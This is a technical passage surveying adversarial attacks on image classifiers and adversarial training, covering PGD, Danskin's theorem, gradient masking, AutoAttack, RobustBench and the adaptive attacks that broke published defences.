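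DeepFool showed that decision boundaries were much closer to inputs than one-step attacks had suggested, and that a poor attack can distort a comparison between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples, then measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overstated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

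### Universal perturbations

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single perturbation v could change the labels of most images. They required ‖v‖ to stay within a fixed limit and the label of x + v to differ from the label of x for at least a chosen share of images.

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and works through a set of training images. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would change the label, adds this to v, and projects v back within the limit. It passes through the set repeatedly until v changes enough of the labels.

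With 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels on 50,000 new ImageNet images, depending on the network. That limit is two and a half times the customary ImageNet budget, and the percentages include changed labels on images the network had already misclassified. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of labels. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of five other networks.

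Universal perturbations showed that a network's decision boundaries near different images face in related directions. If the directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise with the same effect, at least ten times its actual size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label of each of many images, and found that most of these perturbations lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed nearly 38% of labels on new images, while a random vector of the same ℓ2 size from the whole space changed 10%.

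### Attacks through a surrogate model

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one to imitate the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the target's output labels. They used the target to label a few images and trained a surrogate on the results. They then moved each image slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, labeled the new images the same way, and retrained. Each round doubled the training set and added images whose labels were most useful for learning the target's decision boundaries. Random noise did not work as training data because it looked nothing like the target's normal inputs.

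Their main target was a digit classifier with about 95% accuracy, which the company MetaMind had trained automatically on MNIST data they had uploaded. They started with 100 digits they drew by hand, and after six rounds they had 6,400 labelled images and a surrogate with only 67% accuracy. They applied FGSM to the surrogate with ε = 0.3, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.7% of the resulting images. When they started with 150 MNIST test digits instead, it misclassified 84.2%. A surrogate's gradients can evidently be useful for an attack even when its accuracy is mediocre. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduced the number of queries, and needed labels for only 800 inputs to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

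Extra steps strengthen white-box attacks but can make perturbations transfer less well to other networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with a budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, and the iterative version fooled it on 99.6%. On another network, Inception-v3, FGSM succeeded on 32.8% of images and the iterative version on only 17.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the extra steps exploit details specific to ResNet-50.

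Later attacks counter this by averaging gradients over successive steps, nearby points or transformed copies of the image. The best of more than 100 methods in one benchmark combines random perturbations with many image transformations. It fooled Inception-v3 on 98.7% of images and a vision transformer, whose design is very different from ResNet-50's, on 90.6%.

### Attacks by queries

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient without a surrogate by changing the image slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. Testing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient of an ImageNet picture, so practical attacks need a method that uses fewer queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, which was a harder target than the classifiers in the surrogate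 experiments because Google had trained it on its own data.

*Square Attack* (2019) uses no gradients. It randomly changes a square patch of the image, keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error, and repeats. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three standard networks, it had the lowest failure rate of the query attacks compared, with 0.0% on two of the networks. It even outperformed white-box PGD on several other models, so PGD must have missed perturbations within the budget on those models. This helps explain why the standard test suite combines gradient attacks with Square Attack.

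## Training against projected gradient descent

### Training on one-step examples

FGSM made adversarial training much cheaper, because each training image needs only one extra gradient instead of a full L-BFGS search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST to minimise

½·L(θ, x, y) + ½·L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇xL(θ, x, y)), y).

The training program gives each digit and its FGSM version equal weight, and recomputes the FGSM version as the network changes. This reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. By comparison, a network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with uniform noise of up to ε misclassified 90.4%.

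They also found that perturbations computed on an undefended network gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%, slightly more than the 17.9% from perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network itself. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so FGSM evidently missed some perturbations that would have worked.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) showed on ImageNet that training against a one-step attack may not protect a network against an attack with many steps. Its main training method moved each image one step towards the class the network considered least likely. With ε = 16 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255, the trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly under this attack, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Under the same attack divided into many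 small steps, the trained network classified 1.5% correctly and the ordinary network 0.7%.

After training with FGSM, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues called this higher accuracy on perturbed images label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction of the perturbation, and its single step changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect vanished when they computed perturbations without the true label, or in many steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even without true labels and suggests that it happens because, after one-step training, a full step along the gradient at the clean image can lower the loss. Under either explanation, the network becomes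 accurate on a narrow set of perturbations and remains vulnerable to others.

Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. A network trained on FGSM examples classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly, but none of the images perturbed by seven steps of PGD. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

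### The min-max problem

Instead of starting from a particular attack, Mądry and colleagues started from the property they wanted a classifier to have. They looked for the weights θ that minimise

ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the maximum is over every perturbation δ in the permitted set S, and E is the average over images and their labels. If the loss on a picture is 0.1 without a perturbation and 3 at the worst point in the box around it, ordinary training counts 0.1 and this objective counts 3. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the developer's.

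Problems of this form go back to the work of the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. Two groups applied the idea to neural networks in 2015, but they used one-step attacks to approximate the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues point out that one of those groups reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. A perturbation of that size can turn every image grey, so the figure could not have measured true robustness.

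In logistic regression, the inner maximum has an exact formula. If the label y is −1 or 1, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and the largest loss within an ℓ∞ budget is

ln(1 + exp(ε Σ|wᵢ| − y(w·x + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this adversarial loss with a form of weight decay that adds a multiple of Σ|wᵢ| to the loss. The adversarial loss has the sum inside the exponential, so the penalty fades when the classifier is right by a wide margin, whereas weight decay penalises the weights whatever the margin. Deep networks have no such formula for the inner maximum, so developers have to approximate it with an attack.

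### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues used PGD as that attack. Their training procedure repeats the following steps:

1. Take a small batch of labelled training images.
2. For each image, choose a random starting point within the budget and run PGD against the current weights.
3. Replace each image with its perturbed version, keeping the correct label.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the perturbed images, treating the perturbations as fixed.
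5. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

On MNIST, PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01, with a maximum perturbation of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it took seven steps, so each batch needed about eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weights, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the training set because the next pass would start from a new random point.

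### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. This can still give the right gradient. For example, let g(θ, δ) = 2θδ − δ², with δ between −10 and 10. For any θ in the same range, g is largest at δ = θ, so its maximum is φ(θ) = θ², which has a slope of 6 at θ = 3. Holding δ fixed at 3 and differentiating g with respect to θ gives 2δ, which is also 6. The slopes match because the derivative of g with respect to δ is zero at the maximum, so the change in δ contributes nothing to the slope of φ.

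Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, covers the general case. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over a closed and bounded set of perturbations, and suppose that the gradient ∇θg exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. When θ moves in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = max h·∇θg(θ, δ\*),

where the maximum is over all the perturbations δ\* at which g reaches its largest value. If there is only one such δ\*, then ∇φ(θ) = ∇θg(θ, δ\*). The gradient at the worst-case input is then exactly the gradient of the worst-case loss, and a developer can ignore how the attacker would respond to a small change in the weights.

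The perturbation box is closed and bounded, but real networks break the other conditions. Many use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Both have kinks where the gradient does not exist. Madry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on a kink, since these points have zero volume.

A more serious difficulty is that PGD finds local maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem can be applied to a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point. The weight update then lowers the loss for an attacker confined to that region, which is useful, but the loss could rise elsewhere in the box.

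The theorem also gives a single gradient only when the maximiser is unique. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that, for any maximiser with a nonzero gradient, a small step against that gradient lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved it. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) gives a short counterexample. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step against it makes θ negative, which raises |θ|. Mądry and colleagues had shown that φ rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but |θ| rises in both directions from zero.

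This error seems to have mattered little in practice. Latorre and colleagues designed a method that uses several maximisers to find a direction that actually reduces the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it gained robustness faster early in training, but ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with the usual combination of components, for reasons that current theory cannot explain. In the original experiments, the loss on PGD examples also fell steadily throughout training. Danskin's theorem motivates the training loop well, but the evidence that the loop works is experimental.

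### The conjecture about first-order attacks

Training against PGD makes sense only if PGD comes close to the inner maximum. The main evidence that it does is the experiment with 100,000 random starts on each of ten images, in which PGD reached widely separated maxima with very similar losses. In most runs the loss levelled off after a few steps. The perturbations at different maxima were nearly perpendicular. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point in the box. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would have missed them.

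Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD finds. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist every other attack of this kind. They compared this to modern cryptography, which aims at security against attackers with limited computing time. They instead limited the attacker to gradient information, reasoning that nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on it.

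The comparison with cryptography overstates the support for the conjecture. Cryptographers usually base security on a precisely stated problem that many people have tried and failed to solve, whereas this conjecture rested on ten images and a handful of networks. Random restarts are also likely to miss a high, narrow peak, because they are best at finding maxima that PGD can reach from many starting points. The conjecture also does not cover attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack. It is best read as a testable prediction about particular networks.

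### Larger networks

A robust classifier's decision boundary is harder to learn than an ordinary classifier's because it must separate the whole boxes of perturbed images around the training images, not just the training images themselves. A straight line may separate two groups of points and still cut through the squares around them.

To see how much capacity PGD training requires, Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny MNIST network, with convolutional layers of two and four filters and a hidden layer of 64 neurons, and repeatedly doubled its size. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that a network applies at every position in an image. Under PGD training, the smallest networks assigned every digit to the same class, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training. As capacity grew, the loss on PGD examples fell. Larger networks were also somewhat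 more resistant to one-step attacks, even when trained without adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide:

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | unmodified | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
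| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but accuracy under the 20-step attack by only 2.1. On this dataset, it helped mostly by limiting the loss of clean accuracy that PGD training causes.

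Capacity may also help explain why Kurakin and colleagues had abandoned many-step training a few months earlier. When they tried it on ImageNet, they gained no robustness and accuracy on clean images fell substantially, and they suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Their experiments also differed in using ImageNet, which has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and budgets of up to 16/255, four times the limit that later became customary for ImageNet.

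### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper, 100 steps of PGD with the best of 20 random starts. FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design from 99.2% to 6.4%.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. Adversarial training raised the wide network's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness "still far from satisfactory". The top-ranked entry on the RobustBench leaderboard has since reached 73.71%.

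Attacks through a surrogate did less damage, and their effect depended heavily on how the surrogate was trained. PGD perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the wide CIFAR-10 network left the robust network with 86.0% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy. Perturbations from a second PGD-trained network reduced it to 64.2%. Testing with only ordinarily trained surrogates would therefore have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

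### The public challenge

Mądry and colleagues then invited other researchers to attack their networks. For the *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they released the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret. They published a cryptographic hash of the weights file to show that they would not change the network during the contest. Contestants sent in perturbed copies of all 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the organisers ran the secret network on them.

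The best black-box entry, which used a network trained to generate perturbations, reduced accuracy to 92.76%. The second best ran PGD against three independently trained robust copies and reduced accuracy to 93.54%. The organisers released the weights in October 2017 and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks in November, starting with their own result of 89.62% for 100-step PGD with 50 random starts. Researchers submitted twelve better attacks over nearly four years, but the best, in August 2021, lowered accuracy only to 88.00%. Square Attack reached 88.25%.

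The companion *CIFAR10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) followed the same format. No outside black-box attack beat the organisers' own, which reduced the model's accuracy to 63.39%. After they released the weights, their 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 47.04%. By August 2018, adding ten random restarts had lowered it to 45.21%, and an attack of a different design had lowered it to 44.71%.

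The conjecture held up well for these networks and budgets. In years of attempts on the MNIST network, researchers found errors on fewer than 2% of digits beyond those that a thorough PGD attack had already found. By contrast, many defences of the period lost nearly all their measured robustness once someone designed a better attack.

### What the word "guarantee" covers

Mądry and colleagues describe the min-max problem as specifying a "concrete security guarantee", which is correct in one sense. When a classifier gets an image wrong, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average worst-case loss of ρ(θ) = 0.1 would therefore mean that at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of images could have any successful perturbation within the budget. This bound would hold against every attack, including attacks not yet invented.

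However, no one knows ρ(θ) for these networks. PGD gives the loss at one point in the box, which cannot exceed the maximum over the box, so the average loss researchers measure is a lower bound on ρ(θ). A measured loss of 0.1 shows only that the tested attacks seldom succeed. Proving that no perturbation works requires different methods, which compute an upper bound on the loss over the entire box.

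PGD can also miss an error because it maximises cross-entropy, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Cevher gives an example with four classes, the first of which is correct. One perturbation produces probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, which is an error with a loss of 0.71. Another produces 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The classifier still gives the right answer, but the loss is 1.35, so PGD would select this perturbation over the one that causes an error.

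Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, therefore proposed separate objectives for the attacker and the developer. The attacker tries to raise the score of some wrong class above that of the correct class, while the developer continues to minimise cross-entropy. Results in Cevher's lecture suggest that the change mainly prevents a loss of robustness late in training. With ten attack steps each, the best network from the old method scored 44.4% on CIFAR-10 under a stronger version of PGD, and the best from the new method scored 44.3%.

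### Thresholding on MNIST

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights, and they traced its robustness to the first layer. This layer had 32 filters but used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel value x, where α and β are constants, so it outputs zero for pixels below a threshold and a rescaled value for the rest. MNIST backgrounds are black, with a value of 0. If the threshold is at least 0.3, an attacker who can raise a background pixel to at most 0.3 cannot change the filter's output for that pixel.

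Developers can get much of this protection without adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rounding inputs to black or white makes a standard network about as robust as the Mądry network. Rounding restores a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 or a white pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7, so only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes are left to attack. But when Mądry and colleagues built the features they had observed into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test digit. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) combined built-in thresholds with adversarial training. The thresholds greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits needed for good robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colours fill the whole range of pixel values.

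A threshold gives little protection against an attacker who can change a few pixels by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the contest's ℓ∞ limit and found perturbations that transferred to the network with little visible distortion. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, even with a budget of 4.5, at which people might struggle to read the digits. But Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that the network was highly vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations and to changes to a few pixels.

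Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explained the contradiction. They trained a network in the same way and tested it with an ℓ2 budget of 2. Its accuracy was high under PGD but fell to 11.3% when they added attacks that use the network's decisions instead of its gradients. An ordinary network scored 8.5%. For a black pixel, the filter's output stays at zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. An ℓ2 attacker can push some pixels past the threshold, but has to find them without using the gradient. Learning to resist ℓ∞ attacks had also masked the network's gradients against ℓ2 attacks.

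Tramèr and Boneh also found that this ℓ∞-trained network had a lower training loss under ℓ2 PGD than a network trained against ℓ2 PGD, even though the second network was much more robust to ℓ2 attacks. Training on the min-max objective by minimising the loss that PGD finds can therefore produce masked gradients instead of real robustness. This happened when they trained a network against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). The network again learned thresholds, and its accuracy fell to 52% under gradient-free attacks.

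Robustness to one norm also poorly predicted robustness to another on CIFAR-10. A network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 classified 71.0% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 perturbation for each image. Training on whichever of the two perturbations was worse for each image raised the latter figure to 61.1%.

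## How claims of robustness are tested

Robust accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound, since the attack may miss perturbations that work. Suppose a network classifies all 100 images in a test set correctly, but successful perturbations exist within the budget for 70 of them. Its true robust accuracy is 30%, but an attack that succeeds on only 20 images would give a figure of 80%. A developer can raise that figure just by making the attack less effective. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, whereas defending the claim requires showing that no attack can succeed.

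Each attack gives an upper bound on a model's accuracy under the worst perturbations, and running more attacks can only lower that bound. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several and counting the most damaging result for each image. If the true figure is 30% on 100 images, and two attacks each fool the model on 50 of them with 30 in common, together they fool it on 70, and the bound drops from 50% to 30%. Certificates, which prove that no perturbation within a stated size changes the model's answer, give a lower bound.

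### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, the flaw in defensive distillation, makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Multiplying a network's scores by a constant can cause it. If a two-class network scores the correct class 5 points above the other, it gives the correct class a probability p of 0.993. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − p, here about 0.007, which is small but usable. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no image's label, so all the adversarial examples remain, but it widens the gap between the scores to 500 and shrinks 1 − p to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The arithmetic that networks normally use cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

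Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 network whose measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under a version of PGD that maximised cross-entropy, but other attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant before running PGD also gave a much more realistic estimate of its robustness. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the same division is a simple way to break defensive distillation.

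### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on gradient masking that results from how the defence is built, which the researchers called obfuscated gradients. They described three forms of it.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the defence is numerically unstable or has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, a method they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The defence's developers had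 reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, which the new attack reduced to 0%.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence alters the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. One such defence resized each ImageNet picture by a random amount and padded it with zeros. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought an attack that covered many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random draws at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation.

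In defences that run a network many times and feed each output into the next run, the gradient can vanish (shrink to almost nothing) or explode (grow out of control). PixelDefend, for example, shifts each image towards a more probable one before classifying it, using a generative model that has learned which images are likely. Its reported accuracy was 46%, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% by approximating the gradient instead of computing it through every run.

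The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST because its imperfect image-cleaning step happened to disrupt the attack.

The remaining two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. Cascade adversarial training, for which much less had been claimed, kept about 15% against perturbations of up to 0.015, where PGD training kept more than 70%.

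Adding a masking defence to adversarial training could make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training alone. The developers had trained the network against an attack that their own encoding weakened, so the network did not learn to resist a strong one.

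### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it tests. Hardly any developers of defences tried one in 2017, and about a third did in 2018. By 2020 nearly all did, and Tramèr and colleagues asked whether the resulting claims had become reliable. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended network. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

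One of the defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can switch many neurons on or off, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is valid only in a very small region. The developers intended this, and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

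Sometimes the masking was a programming accident. One defence combined several networks using error-correcting codes, and its code in effect computed log(exp(y)). This is mathematically equal to y, but computing it this way made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the operation, changed the loss, and ran the attack five times against each of the nine wrong classes. Accuracy dropped from a reported 57% to under 5%.

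Another defence added noise to an image and measured how much the scores changed, in order to detect adversarial examples. This worked against standard attacks because PGD tends to produce images that the network classifies with abnormally high confidence, while Carlini and Wagner's attack produces images abnormally close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image from another class and searched for a perturbation that would give the attacked image the same scores. When they averaged over the noise, their attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector, which had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, caught none of the perturbed images.

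These attacks used known techniques and were generally simpler than the ones in the original papers. The choice of technique varied between defences, and no single attack would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### Warning signs

A faulty evaluation often produces results that a working attack could not. Athalye and colleagues list five:

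- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reduce accuracy to 0%.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

The error-correcting defence failed the large-budget check. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, and they took the drop in accuracy from smaller budgets as evidence that they had not masked the gradients. But an attacker with that budget can turn every picture the same grey, which should reduce accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10% or less. Their attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples.

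Thermometer encoding failed the black-box check because perturbations transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Reported accuracy can also be implausibly high. For one of the thirteen defences, it was over 75% on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to alter the digit that people see.

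These signs are useful but not conclusive. A defence can pass every check and still fall to an attack that nobody has tried.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning it to the defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

| Attack | Method | What it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
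| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | Robustness that came from a badly chosen step size |
| Auto-PGD with a ratio loss | The same search, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | Masking by very large scores |
| FAB | A search for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class | Adversarial examples that loss-maximising attacks miss |
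| Square Attack | Random changes to square patches, with 5,000 queries and no gradients | Networks whose gradients are useless |

Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted box. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far.

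The ratio loss divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

loss = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

If the top three scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the highest belongs to the correct class, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. The attack uses a version of this formula adapted to a chosen target class.

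The individual attacks can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. On a network with the k-winners-take-all defence, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein applied the full suite of attacks to 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than in the original evaluation for all but one network, where the difference was only 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for thirteen networks and 30 points for eight. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several later defences that had reported higher accuracy than this network scored lower than it under the full suite, including one that fell from 68.7% to 36.45%.

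### RobustBench's rules

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. When setting up RobustBench, Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those with random steps, and those that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. These three kinds closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the exclusions might bias the leaderboard, since randomness can improve robustness, but no standard test worked reliably on such defences.

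The published rules also require developers to describe their method in a public paper and share the network's weights with the organisers, who run the test themselves. The organisers may temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified. If another attack lowers accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also shows the lower figure.

AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, because this is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing the k-winners-take-all network. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Restarting Square Attack 30 times brought it down to 7.40%, so AutoAttack's figure had still been more than twice as high as it should have been.

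Gradient masking has continued to mislead researchers. The literature review in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites findings from 2025 that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. It also cites work showing that defences which clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, lose their apparent robustness once attackers compute the gradients correctly.

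### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defence that appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. The paper reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised the accuracy to about 78%.

Their network takes four copies of each picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with added noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. It also makes predictions from its intermediate layers, because a perturbation that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car may leave earlier layers still classifying it as a dog. To combine the predictions, the network adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then uses a score such as the third highest for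 each class instead of the average. An attacker who raises one layer's score for "car" may only cause a different layer to supply the deciding score.

As a second kind of evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that perturbations computed against the network looked like recognisable features of the target class rather than noise. They took this as a sign that the network had learned to process images more as people do.

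Yet the design obstructs gradient attacks. The noise changes the gradient from one draw to the next, and the rule for combining scores passes the gradient through whichever layer supplies the deciding score at that moment. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) describes an adaptive attack that, in its corrected version, reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. The networks with the highest reported accuracy were not public, so the evaluators trained their own from the released code, which is why the starting figure was 62% rather than 72%.

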